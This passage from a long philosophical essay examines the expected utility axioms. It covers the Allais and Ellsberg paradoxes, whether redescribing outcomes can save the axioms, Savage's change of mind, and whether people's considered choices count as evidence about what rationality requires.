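A person can break any of these axioms by mistake. Someone may choose D over C because they can't tell a 10 percent chance from an 11 percent one, or fail to rank two careers because they know little about either. These cases are not evidence about an ideal agent, who knows the exact odds and what each outcome would be like, and has worked out everything that follows. The only thing the ideal agent doesn't know is which outcome will occur, because if it knew that, there would be no gamble.

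A critic therefore has to show that the agent has a reason for breaking the axiom and would still have it after learning everything relevant and thinking it through. Concern for the worst outcome seems to pass this test. An agent can know that B has exactly a 1 percent chance of paying nothing, foresee every later choice, and still think that this chance deserves more weight than its probability. The remaining dispute is whether this concern is a good reason, given that an agent who acts on it must either turn down free information or keep to plans they would later prefer to drop.

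A critic of completeness has to explain why further thought would leave the two careers unranked, since a defender expects it to reveal a preference the person already had. The counterexample to continuity works only if the believer still values eternal life infinitely after seeing how little anything else can then affect their choices.

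## The view that the axioms say nothing until outcomes are described

In 1950 Marschak described a mountaineer who would rather live than die but prefers a climb with a 95 percent chance of survival to a safe day at home. If the only outcomes are life and death, no utility function fits these preferences, because a gamble between two outcomes can't have a higher expected utility than the better of them. If surviving the climb counts as a different outcome from surviving at home, the preferences break no axiom. Mongin, in *Duhemian Themes in Expected Utility Theory*, reports that Marschak thought it best to regard the preferences as irrational.

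On one view, this example shows that the theorem is a claim about people or rational agents only once somebody specifies what counts as an outcome, an option and a preference. Until then, it is mathematics about a set of outcomes, the lotteries over them and a relation between those lotteries, and the question of whether the mountaineer satisfies the axioms has no answer.

Mongin calls the theory "too terse" to have a single interpretation. The probabilities in a lottery may come from a real ticket, the rules of a card game or the agent's own estimates. "Preference" is equally open to interpretation. The axioms concern preferences, but experimenters observe choices, which may differ from preferences when a subject treats the experiment as a contest with the experimenter.

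Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019) say in *What are axiomatizations good for?* that deciding what counts as data is also a substantial step. Economists often assume that they could observe what a household would buy at any prices, even if a car cost $10 and gasoline cost $5,000 a gallon, though nobody expects to see what people buy at those prices.

### Judging agents and interpreting them

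Philosophers use the theory in two ways, and each tests something different. One use is to guide or judge choice. You start from what an agent cares about and test the agent by checking whether their preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms.

The theorem gives limited guidance. The forum post *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory* points out that, on the standard approach, preferences come first and utilities only describe them, so an agent does not prefer an act because it has a higher expected utility. You can use the theorem to work out what your view of Bangkok implies about gambles you have never considered, but it can't guide you if you have no preferences yet.

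The other use is to interpret an agent by working out what they believe and want from what they do. If a neighbor carries an umbrella on a clear morning, you suppose they expect rain or badly want to stay dry. Further choices help you decide between these explanations. The philosopher David Lewis held that decision theory is just this everyday psychology in formal language, a view that Mongin (2018) rejects as too simple.

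An interpreter assumes that an agent roughly satisfies the axioms, and tests which beliefs and desires fit the agent's behavior. If a neighbor leaves their umbrella at home during a storm, the interpreter first revises the beliefs and desires attributed to the neighbor, and concludes that the neighbor is irrational only if every other explanation is far-fetched. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this view on which expected utility theory is a way of organizing an agent's attitudes so that we can identify, measure and perhaps criticize them, rather than a standard that anyone could fail.

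Someone using the axioms to judge an agent may see the Allais choices as a mistake, while someone using them to interpret the agent would take the same choices as evidence that it cares about something besides money.

### Allais's problem with regret in the outcomes

Allais's problems no longer produce a contradiction if winning nothing with B, after passing up a sure million, is a worse outcome than winning nothing with D. To see how this works, give plain nothing a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, $5 million a utility of 1.5, and nothing after passing up a sure million a utility of −5. The options then score as follows:

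| Option | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−5) | 0.99 |
| C | 0.11 × 1 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 × 1.5 | 0.15 |

The agent chooses A and D and maximizes expected utility in both choices. Independence no longer links the two problems, because replacing the shared 89 percent chance of a million with plain nothing doesn't turn B into D: B still has a 1 percent chance of the regretful outcome, which D doesn't contain.

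With these utilities, the agent chooses A only if the regretful outcome is worth less than −4. Regret must therefore lower the utility of getting nothing by more than four times what $1 million would add to it. If $5 million were worth 1.2, any value below −1 would be enough.

This repair creates a problem because completeness then requires the agent to rank lotteries that nobody could face. The theorem covers every lottery over the outcomes, including one with an even chance of getting nothing without having passed up a sure million and getting nothing after passing one up. Nobody could face that lottery, since a sure million either was available beforehand or wasn't.

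The forum essay *VNM expected utility theory* faces a related difficulty in the case of a parent who has one car to give and doesn't mind whether the son or the daughter gets it. The parent would rather toss a coin than pick one, because a toss is fair. Independence forbids this preference unless getting the car by a fair toss is a different outcome from being given it without one. But that description makes the source of the chances part of the prize, and the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care about the source.

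The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids impossible lotteries, because agents rank only propositions they consider possible. But under the theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for this theory in the 1960s, the same preferences can fit several different assignments of probabilities and utilities. The theory therefore loses much of the precision that von Neumann and Morgenstern had wanted in measuring preferences.

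### Saving any choice at all

The same method can make almost any choices fit the axioms. The job candidate whom the dean exploited preferred contract A to B, B to C and C to A. If we treat "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" as different outcomes, and do the same for the other contracts, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one of the candidate's choices. We can then remove the cycle by assigning a utility of 1 to the three outcomes the candidate chose and 0 to the other three. This would work equally well if the candidate had made the opposite choice every time.

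Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, make this complaint using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but takes the smallest when only the smaller two are offered. This breaks the basic condition that removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice. But we could also describe each outcome by the slices the guest leaves for others. The two plates would then have no outcome in common, so the condition would not apply and the guest could not break it.

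Describing the slices by rank works better, because the guest is being polite and always takes the second-largest. The condition still seems to have some content under this description, though Baccelli and Mongin think it has none. Both plates have a second-largest slice, so a guest who took it from the three and then took the largest from the two would break the condition. A redescription can have content if the same outcome appears in more than one choice.

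Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behavior can fit expected utility theory as philosophers use it, because we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. Schwarz considers the dispute largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, so they make utility depend on material goods. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue goals in light of information, so they let utility cover everything the agent ultimately cares about.

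The dispute is about more than words for someone who wants to test the descriptive claim or defend the normative one, because each claim needs a different limit on how we may describe outcomes.

### What a test of the descriptive claim needs

If outcomes are amounts of money, the Allais choices conflict with the axioms. A defender who adds regret to the outcomes only after seeing those choices, and picks −5 because it fits them, has not made a prediction that could have failed. To make the descriptive claim testable, researchers must fix the outcomes before collecting the data or measure any added outcomes independently.

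The regret explanation can pass or fail a test of this kind. The test is a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Losing this gamble also means getting nothing after passing up a sure million. B contains this gamble, so independence implies that anyone who prefers A to B also prefers the sure million to the gamble. With the utilities above, the gamble has an expected utility of 10/11, or about 0.91, so the agent takes the million. Someone who chose A but preferred the gamble to a sure million would refute this explanation.

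An experimenter could also measure the regret directly. If $5 million has a utility of 1.5, an agent with a regret of −5 trades a sure $1 million for a gamble on $5 million only when the chance of getting nothing is below 1 in 13. An agent who would accept a 15 percent chance of getting nothing has a regret of only about −1.8, and should choose B over A.

A defender could reply to a failed test by redescribing the outcomes again, perhaps by claiming that losing on a 1 percent chance feels worse than losing on a 9 percent chance. That claim may be true, but it needs its own evidence. Otherwise the defender could explain away any failed test by adding another distinction.

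Baccelli and Mongin considered redescriptions that use economists' existing formal theories of regret and disappointment instead of a number chosen by hand. They conclude that such a redescription can keep the threatened axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, but not both. This doesn't make the calculation with −5 inconsistent, but it does mean that a defender who mentions regret still needs a theory of when people feel it and how strongly.

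### Why an experiment does not isolate one axiom

Even with the outcomes fixed, a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists derive a prediction from a group of hypotheses, so when it fails, they learn only that at least one of them is wrong. Mongin applies this argument to the VNM axioms. An experimenter who tests them also assumes that subjects understand the probabilities, that their choices express their preferences, and that people behave in ordinary life as they do in the laboratory.

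The argument that Allais's choices violate independence in particular also relies on the assumption that a two-stage gamble and the equivalent single draw are the same lottery. A subject might reject this assumption because they don't know how to multiply the chances, doubt that the two stages are independent, or enjoy a game with several rounds, like a poker player who stays in with a poor hand.

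Mongin points out that an experimenter can test independence separately by presenting the options in stages. When Conlisk did this in 1989, subjects violated independence much less often than in the usual Allais problems, and the violations were irregular. Critics of expected utility had generally blamed independence, on evidence Mongin considers meager. With the usual list of axioms, they could conclude only that independence and the assumption about stages were jointly at fault.

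The qualification about the usual list matters because we could combine the two assumptions into a single condition on one-stage lotteries. The same experiments would then count against that condition. Which axiom an experiment refutes therefore depends partly on how theorists divide the theory into axioms.

Another of Allais's experiments gave evidence against the theory as a whole without showing which assumption failed. One way to measure a person's utility for money is to name a gamble and find the sure sum that the person considers just as good. Another is to name a sure sum and find the chance of winning that makes a gamble just as good. Once you fix the zero and the unit, the theorem allows only one utility function, so the two methods should agree. They disagreed for all 16 of Allais's subjects. Independence or the assumption about stages may have failed, but both methods also rely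 on continuity and on part of the requirement that preferences form an ordering.

None of this overturns the evidence against the descriptive claim that people satisfy the axioms together. Mongin thinks decision theorists were right to consider the theory refuted after decades of accumulating evidence. These points matter more to someone who wants to use the experiments to argue against independence as a norm. If subjects make the Allais choices because they can't combine two stages of chance, their choices are not evidence that they reject independence.

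### What axioms are for

If experiments rarely test axioms one at a time, economists may wonder why they should use axioms at all. Gilboa and colleagues argue that restating a theory as axioms cannot make it fit the data better, because an axiomatization is a proof that two descriptions of the same behavior are equivalent. If 78 percent of people in a dataset choose as if they maximize a utility function, then 78 percent satisfy the equivalent axioms.

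They answer that axioms serve to persuade, by giving people arguments they would accept and use again themselves. This is straightforward for normative purposes. People advised to maximize a function may think the advice reflects a mathematician's misunderstanding of human life, but most will agree that their preferences should be transitive.

Axioms can also persuade economists who only want to describe behavior, if the data can't settle which theory to use. Around 1950, nobody could know how well expected utility would work in theories of insurance or finance that did not yet exist. Samuelson and Marschak came to favor it largely because of arguments about the axioms, many of which Savage made in his letters.

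Prospect theory is a later example. The 1979 version covered only simple gambles, and the obvious way to extend it to gambles with many outcomes implied that people could choose stochastically dominated options. Theorists preferred an extension that ruled this out, and didn't wait for experiments on complicated gambles, which would have been hard to interpret. Economists may also have to choose between theories that have all failed in some cases. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Tversky used to say that he could refute any axiom with the right experiment.

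Persuasion of this kind works only if the listener and the speaker have the same outcomes in mind. Someone who accepts independence while thinking about raffles for a weekend away has not agreed to ignore regret. They may have accepted the axiom because they assumed each prize's description included everything they cared about.

### Broome's rule

The normative claim needs an account of which differences between outcomes an agent may care about. If an agent may care about any difference, no pattern of choices is irrational. If only amounts of money count, the polite guest would be irrational for making the same choices among cash prizes instead of slices.

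To limit how finely outcomes can be distinguished, the philosopher John Broome proposed in 1991 that two outcomes are different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's similar version treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them.

Broome's rule gives sensible results in the easy cases. It is rational to prefer being polite to being greedy, so taking a slice of cake is a different outcome when the slice is the largest on the plate, and the guest violates no condition. Once the job candidate has the professorship, it doesn't seem rational for them to care which lower post was the alternative. Contract A is therefore the same outcome in both comparisons, and the candidate's preferences violate transitivity.

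But in each case we had to decide what it is rational to care about before we could apply the axiom. We can't use the axioms to decide this, because they apply only to outcomes we have already told apart. Whether the mountaineer satisfies the axioms depends on whether it is rational to enjoy surviving danger, so Marschak and a keen climber could agree on every axiom and still disagree about whether the climber is irrational.

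This doesn't make the rule circular in general, because we can judge that a professorship is the same prize whatever the alternative was without having any view about cycles. We can then use transitivity to criticize the candidate. The rule also works well for feelings of regret. It is surely rational to prefer winning nothing without feeling terrible about it to winning nothing and feeling terrible, so a person who makes the Allais choices to avoid that feeling can satisfy independence.

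Broome's rule is least helpful where independence is most in dispute. Suppose someone expects no regret but thinks that a small chance of losing a sure million deserves extra weight. To apply the rule, we must first decide whether it is rational to prefer getting nothing when no sure million was on offer to getting nothing after passing one up, when the two would feel the same. This person's preferences violate independence if the answer is no, but not if it is yes. The answer depends on whether what might have happened can matter to a rational agent, which is very close to what the two sides already disagreed about. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that redescription only postpones the choice between defending the axiom and defending the preferences that conflict with it.

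Schwarz rejects the rule for a different reason. Suppose someone prefers banknotes with even serial numbers and pays a dollar to exchange an odd one for an even one. If rationality requires indifference between the notes, then Broome's rule makes them the same outcome, and this person has paid a dollar for nothing. Schwarz thinks the person acted as they should, given what they want, but that the desire itself is irrational. We should therefore let outcomes include whatever the agent cares about, and criticize strange desires separately.

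This seems the better way to describe the person with the banknotes, and it leaves the norm with more content than the remark about fitting any behavior suggests. Any behavior fits some set of desires, but it may not fit the desires the agent actually has. For example, an investor who cares only about money and feels no regret might make the Allais choices. We could make those choices consistent by adding an outcome worth −5, but that would attribute to the investor a dislike they don't have.

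To reach this verdict, we need to know what the investor cares about apart from the choices we are judging. We can appeal to such knowledge if preferences are judgments, but an economist who takes preferences to be only choices can't. Buchak's risk-weighted agents also remain in dispute. Schwarz would include their concern about risk in the outcomes, so that they maximize expected utility, but Buchak argues against redescribing outcomes this way.

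### Expected utility as an analogy

People deciding how to act face the same difficulty in practice. Someone planning a holiday has to decide which destinations to consider and which features of each matter before any axiom applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that describing the problem lies outside the theory. This avoids an endless regress in which people need decision theory to choose a description, and then need it again to choose how to describe that choice. A choice can still be rational if the person has good reason to think that no other description would have led to a better choice by their own standards.

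Shafer gives the description a larger role. He argues that people often construct their probabilities and preferences, rather than having settled ones for an analyst to discover. They also construct the simplified picture of the decision in which they make these judgments, which Savage called a small world. In his view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a person's problem to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The analogy may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument supports a decision better. Binmore (2017) has a related worry that the axiomatic method makes theorists overlook whatever they have left out of the formalism.

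If Shafer is right, the axioms have more force in some problems than in others. Allais's problems are already games of chance with stated odds, so the analogy with gambling can fail only because the person cares about something a gambler would ignore, such as regret. The analogy is much weaker for someone choosing between the army and the priesthood, who has no list of possible lives and no odds for them. That person could make up both and calculate an answer, but if they then chose the other career, they might only be rejecting the comparison with a gambler.

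## Whether human choices can be evidence about rationality

Critics of the VNM axioms sometimes argue that many people violate independence, so rationality does not require it. As it stands, this argument is invalid. To make it valid, a critic has to add a bridge premise, an assumption that links what people do to what rationality requires:

1. Many people violate independence.
2. If many people violate a principle, rationality does not require it.
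3. So rationality does not require independence.

The second line is the bridge premise, and people's common mistakes in long division show that it is false. A critic also can't rely on the principle that nobody ought to do what they cannot do, because people can satisfy independence in Allais's problems, by choosing A and C or B and D, and many do. Even if they couldn't, their inability would only excuse them, whereas the normative claim is usually about an ideal agent.

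More serious proposals count only some people's choices, or only the choices that people stand by after thinking about them.

### Allais's experimental definition of rationality

By the 1952 Paris conference, few decision theorists thought that expected utility described people accurately. Mongin reports that Marschak found it too rigid to do so, that Samuelson thought it explained little about real people, and that only Friedman tried at any length to turn the discussion to actual behavior. Allais wanted to use people's choices to settle a different question, whether rational agents should maximize expected utility. He proposed an "experimental definition of rationality", which meant finding people whom everyone considers rational and observing how they choose between gambles.

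Allais assumed that if people he considered rational violate a principle, rationality does not require it. To avoid assuming his conclusion, he needed a reason to consider them rational that did not depend on how they choose between gambles. Guala (1999), in *Economics and the Laboratory*, explains that Allais looked for people whose goals do not conflict and who choose suitable means to achieve those goals.

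The premise still depends on good judgment in ordinary matters carrying over to gambles. A person can run a business sensibly and still misjudge a small probability. Allais reduced the risk of such errors by choosing people who understood probability. In 1952 he sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter version to members of his Paris seminar, and in the 1970s he analyzed 101 sets of answers. In his two problems, 46 percent of the answers violated expected utility. Allais had selected people roughly by academic reputation and exam results, which Mongin doubts are good signs of rationality.

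Even if we accept that the people sampled were rational, their choices support only part of what Allais believed. If about half of them violate expected utility, then a person can violate it and still be rational. But Allais also suggested that obeying independence could be irrational for a very prudent person, and an almost even split does not support that.

### Savage changes his mind

Savage was the kind of person Allais had in mind. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) describes how Allais put his two problems to Savage over lunch at the Paris conference. Savage chose A and D, contradicting the theory he had come to present. He later wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* that he still felt drawn to these choices but had corrected an error by changing the second one from D to C.

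He had imagined each option as a lottery with 100 tickets, with prizes half the size of those in the usual version:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage reasoned that if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, his choice makes no difference in either problem. If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, both problems offer him the same choice between $500,000 for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he should choose A in the first problem and C in the second.

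Allais's definition leaves open whether Savage's choices at lunch or his later ones count. Mongin takes Allais to mean a person who has considered everything and will not later change their mind, even when an opponent argues with them. On that reading, Savage's first choices don't count, and his final ones satisfy independence. But Allais had thought about the problems just as hard and still defended D. Either both men chose rationally, or careful thought by such people is not a reliable guide to what rationality requires.

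The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage's argument depends on how Savage arranged the tickets. Suppose D wins on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11. Its chance of winning is the same, but the choice between C and D no longer looks like the choice between A and B. This does not refute Savage, because if only the chances matter, D is equally good under both arrangements, and a reason to prefer C under one of them is enough. But Hagen's example does show that the similarity that changed Savage's mind came partly from how he arranged the tickets.

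### Why Savage called it an error

Dietrich and colleagues ask how Savage got from one preference to the other. They start from a point made by the philosopher John Broome: believing that rationality requires a preference does not give you that preference. In Broome's account, reasoning takes you from attitudes you already have to a new one, and it can't remove an attitude. They reconstruct Savage's change of mind in four steps:

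1. He looks at the percentages and finds that he prefers D to C.
2. He looks at the tickets. Assuming that one of the first 11 comes up, he finds that he prefers C. Assuming that one of the others comes up, he is indifferent.
3. He reasons from these attitudes to an overall preference for C.
4. He notices that he now has opposite preferences between C and D, and the old one fades.

Only the third step is reasoning. Savage uses the sure-thing principle as a rule of thought that seems right to him, and never argues that he should prefer C because rationality requires the principle. This is why Dietrich and colleagues think his method could also work on other people.

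They are less convinced that Savage's first choice was an error in the behavioral economists' sense. Economists such as Richard Thaler want to help people avoid choices they would themselves call mistakes, which usually result from inattention, missing information or weak self-control. Savage had read the odds correctly, knew everything relevant about the two options and had not given in to temptation.

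Savage illustrated this with a man who is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling to him. Then he reflects that he would not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car, and he concludes that he has made an error. But he could just as well conclude that he is usually too stingy about radios, because the conflict between his two attitudes does not show which one is wrong.

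The same is true of Allais's problems. The difference between an 89 and a 90 percent chance of nothing seems small when you look at the percentages, but when you look at the tickets, you notice that ticket 1 pays $500,000 under C and nothing under D. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that Savage trusted the tickets because he had built his theory out of states of the world and what happens in each. This was reasonable for him, but someone without that commitment might go through the same steps and lose the preference for C instead, or go back to preferring D as soon as they see the percentages again.

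### Ellsberg's test by reflection

Savage told his readers to ask themselves how they would react if they noticed they were violating one of his maxims. He also accepted that a person who still wants to violate the sure-thing principle after thorough deliberation must give it up or modify it. *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions* (Zappia, 2016) shows that Ellsberg read this as a proposal for testing norms. Ellsberg admired Savage for opening his theory to refutation by any reader.

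Marschak had called the choice of norms a problem in logic, not psychology. Ellsberg replied in his 1962 thesis that logic can show whether a set of axioms is consistent, but that whether people accept them as a guide to their own deliberate decisions is a question of fact.

Ellsberg thought he had found a case where Savage's theory would fail. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on the color of a ball drawn from the urn and win a prize if you are right. Most people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite. The sure-thing principle implies that adding yellow to both bets should not change which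 one they prefer.

The choices in Ellsberg's examples don't violate the VNM axioms, which apply only when the probabilities are given. But his method can be applied to those axioms too. The method relies on the premise that a principle is not a requirement of rationality if people understand it, think carefully and still want to violate it. Ellsberg tried his examples on colleagues. Marschak and Savage were among those who violated the principle being tested, and some of his respondents refused to change their choices.

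Ellsberg also proposed a rule that would justify these choices. You consider every probability that fits what you know, and give some weight to the highest and the rest to the lowest. With a weight of one quarter on the highest, the bets score as follows:

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
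| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A person who follows this rule prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

Guala explains that critics who offer only a strange pair of choices leave defenders of the axioms free to call it a mistake, so critics need at least a sketch of why a rational person would choose that way. Allais complained that Savage had presented his problems to readers without mentioning the theory behind them. A fair test would therefore give people the best argument on each side before asking them to decide.

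Even then, people may keep their choices out of stubbornness or change them out of deference to the experimenter. Well-informed people can also reach opposite conclusions, as Savage and Allais did. If an expert carefully considers the arguments and still violates a principle, that is some evidence that rationality doesn't require it. A defender of the principle can reply that people sometimes persist in logical fallacies, but should then explain where the expert went wrong.

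### Goodman and Cohen

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a more general version of this method in the 1950s. We justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept, and we justify an inference by showing that it follows our rules. When the two conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. Philosophers later named the result "reflective equilibrium", and Mongin points out that Savage's response to Allais is an example. Savage changed his preference to fit the rule, while Allais rejected the rule.

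On this approach, people's judgments about particular cases count for or against a rule, but other considerations can outweigh them. This is the most plausible of the bridge premises. It implies that a choice is evidence only if it reflects what the person considers reasonable, so someone who picks A in a hurry to finish an experiment has given us no evidence about the independence axiom.

In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used a related idea to argue that experiments cannot show ordinary people to be irrational. In his view, the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's considered intuitions, once we put them in order. A psychologist who describes people's underlying ability to reason has to rely on the same intuitions, so the ability can't conflict with the standards. Cohen thought experiments could reveal slips, illusions, a lack of education or a mistake by the experimenters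 about which standard applies, but not a defect in the ability.

Cohen's argument works well for some cases. According to Guala, the students who chose in cycles in Tversky's 1969 experiment believed that transitivity is a basic part of rational choice, so Cohen could say that they made a mistake by their own standards. Allais's problems are harder for him because people's intuitions change when the same problems are presented with tickets instead of percentages, and his argument needs a single set of intuitions to organize.

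Relying on intuitions at all is also a problem. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that some people, even after thinking about it, would accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Their rule agrees with their judgments, so if such agreement were enough, their inference would be justified. A defender of Goodman can answer that people should also test their rules against everything else they know, including probability theory and the arguments of those who disagree. But then much of the justification comes from those arguments, and less of it from a record of what people choose.

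### Gilboa's test

Others have made rationality depend on each person's own standards. The economist Yakov Amihud argued in 1979 that a person's choices cannot show that they are irrational unless they have accepted the axioms. Allais replied that the whole question was which theory to accept.

In 2010, Gilboa offered a more practical version, in which a way of behaving is rational for a person if they do not wish to change it after seeing an analysis of it. Gilboa thought economists should respond to the failures of expected utility by "preaching" it. If people then want to change their choices, the theory has succeeded as a norm.

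This test lets people judge their own choices, and explains why someone might be embarrassed by a cycle but not by the Allais choices. But it makes rationality depend on how well the conflict is explained. A person who can't follow the explanation won't want to change, and so will count as rational. A person may also see the conflict and want to remove it without knowing which choice to change.

Mongin suggests that experimenters select the rational subjects during the experiment. Subjects would make some choices, rate rules such as independence or "prefer certainty when you can get it", and then choose again in new problems. Those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorsed would count as rational, and the experimenter would see how many of them had endorsed each rule. This improves on Allais's method because it selects subjects by what they do rather than by their reputations.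 But subjects who consistently follow a bad rule would also pass. The car buyer who always goes by the feature that stands out most could endorse that rule, follow it and choose in cycles.

### Counting people's judgments

Perhaps a majority's reflection is more reliable than one person's. Suppose most people in a large experiment keep their Allais choices after hearing Savage's argument. Dietrich and colleagues say that on Gilboa's view, this would show that rationality does not require the sure-thing principle for most people. They think Savage would have disagreed, because he saw the principle as similar to a rule of logic. He felt obliged to give up any principle he himself wanted to violate after reflection, but he could consistently defend one that other careful people reject.

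Condorcet's jury theorem shows when a majority's judgment is good evidence. If 101 people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. So before we treat majority support for a principle of choice as evidence for it, we need to know whether people are more likely than not to judge such principles correctly. Their mistakes also have to be independent, but everyone in an experiment reads the same description of the problem, which can lead many of them to the same mistake. Savage's tickets show how much the description can matter.

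A critic of the axioms as a standard for rational agents needs only one person with a good reason for the Allais choices, because a good reason does not become better when more people share it.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute. In 2011 Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans argued that researchers on reasoning often infer an "ought" from an "is". When several standards of correct reasoning compete, researchers find out which one fits people's answers and treat it as correct. Elqayam and Evans recommended that psychologists describe how people think without evaluating it. Keith Stanovich replied that normative models remain very useful in research on decision making, and Katinka Quintelier and Daniel Fessler argued for closer contact between descriptive and normative theories.

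Elqayam and Evans are right that people's answers alone cannot show which standard is correct. If a standard is correct only because it fits those answers, nobody can use it to judge them. But their objection does not apply to Goodman's method, which openly assumes that considered judgments carry some weight and allows other reasons to override them. Even if psychologists stop judging how rational people are, their findings can still be relevant to anyone who wants to know which standard is correct.

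### From an axiom's appeal to people's behavior

Economists have also argued in the other direction, from the appeal of the axioms to a prediction about how people behave. In their 1952 paper, Friedman and Savage said that readers who considered the axioms would find that they would not deliberately violate them, and took this as a reason to suppose that people tend to avoid flagrant violations. Starmer has criticized this step, which was not in Friedman and Savage's 1948 paper.

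This inference also needs the premise that people usually act on the principles they would accept if asked. Savage is a counterexample, because he violated the sure-thing principle at lunch in the year the paper appeared, despite believing in it more firmly than almost anyone.

In a more careful account from 1979, Kahneman and Tversky thought that people normally correct an inconsistency once they notice it, but often have no opportunity to discover it. If so, an axiom's appeal would help predict what people do after they notice a conflict, but would be little help in predicting choices made days apart or between options described in different words. It also would not fully predict the corrected choices because, as Dietrich and colleagues point out, someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x can remove the cycle by changing any of the three preferences.

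The appeal of the axioms is at best weak evidence that people follow them. Friedman and Savage could have used it as a reason to test the theory, but they would still have needed to test it.

### How norms shaped descriptive theories

Guala (2001) argues in *The logic of normative falsification* that ideas about rationality influenced which descriptive theories economists proposed in the early 1980s to replace expected utility.

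Economists had known about apparent violations of transitivity for decades. In 1954 Kenneth May asked college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and found cycles. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but ask a higher price for the unlikely one. If a higher price indicates a preference, this is also a cycle. May's result had little effect on economists. Some economists who studied Lichtenstein and Slovic's result tried to show that the experimental method had produced it, and in the 1980s several proposed explanations that gave up independence to keep transitivity.

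Guala connects this with Allais's short list of requirements, which left out independence. Mark Machina's 1982 theory kept those requirements and replaced independence with the assumption that people become more averse to risk as their prospects improve. On this assumption, people choose the safer A in Allais's first problem because both options are very good, and the riskier D in the second because both are much worse.

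The first version of prospect theory satisfied stochastic dominance only by assuming that people notice and discard dominated options before they compare the rest. Guala suggests that this helps explain why economists at first took only a mild interest in the theory, since they could not read it as an account of rational choice. Quiggin's version, which satisfies dominance without that assumption, was more popular with them.

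Starmer sees these normative demands as obstacles to finding a theory that fits what people do. Guala agrees, but thinks they also helped theorists by narrowing their search. Either way, a theory that economists built to describe people also reflects what economists were willing to call rational.

### Descriptive theories as evidence against independence

Economists have built several theories without the independence axiom in order to describe how people choose. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* cites these theories as a sign that the axiom is too strong a requirement for rationality. A commenter objected to using descriptive theories in this way.

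A descriptive theory of choice is not, by itself, evidence about how people should choose. Kahneman and Tversky did not regard prospect theory as such evidence. They wrote that the departures from expected utility it described must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences".

The essay's inference would also prove too much. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory, published in 1982, gives up transitivity. In this theory, people compare what they get in each state with what the other option would have given them, and one large difference can outweigh several small ones. Suppose three states are equally likely, and three options give these amounts of utility:

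| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Option F is worse than G by 1 in two states and better by 2 in the third. If a difference of 1 has a weight of 1 and a difference of 2 has a weight of 3, the total is −1 − 1 + 3 = 1, so the person prefers F to G. By the same calculation, they prefer G to H and H to F. If the existence of a descriptive theory without independence showed that independence is too strong, regret theory would show the same about transitivity. The essay would then need another reason to keep transitivity while dropping independence.

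The essay could make a better argument from the same history. Allais, and later Loomes and Sugden, offered their theories partly as challenges to expected utility as a norm. Machina gave up independence but kept the requirements on Allais's short list. These theorists had thought hard about the axioms, so their considered judgments carry some weight on Goodman's approach. But Savage, Gustafsson and other experts have thought just as hard and kept independence. To decide between them, we have to examine their reasons, such as the case for resolute choice. The strength of those reasons doesn't depend on whether any economist has built a descriptive theory without independence.

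## Experiments that ask people whether breaking an axiom was a mistake

Two people can make the Allais choices for different reasons. One doesn't notice that the two problems are connected and would gladly change an answer if somebody pointed it out. The other sees the connection and doesn't think it matters. They would get different results on Gilboa's test, which is whether people want to change their behavior after seeing it analyzed. Since their initial choices are the same, an experimenter has to show them the conflict and let them choose again to tell them apart.

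These experiments measure what people endorse on reflection, which is evidence about a norm under Goodman's method. It can't settle whether an ideal agent must follow the norm, because the subjects have ordinary powers of calculation and may reflect for less than a minute. They may take back a reasonable choice or stand by an unreasonable one.

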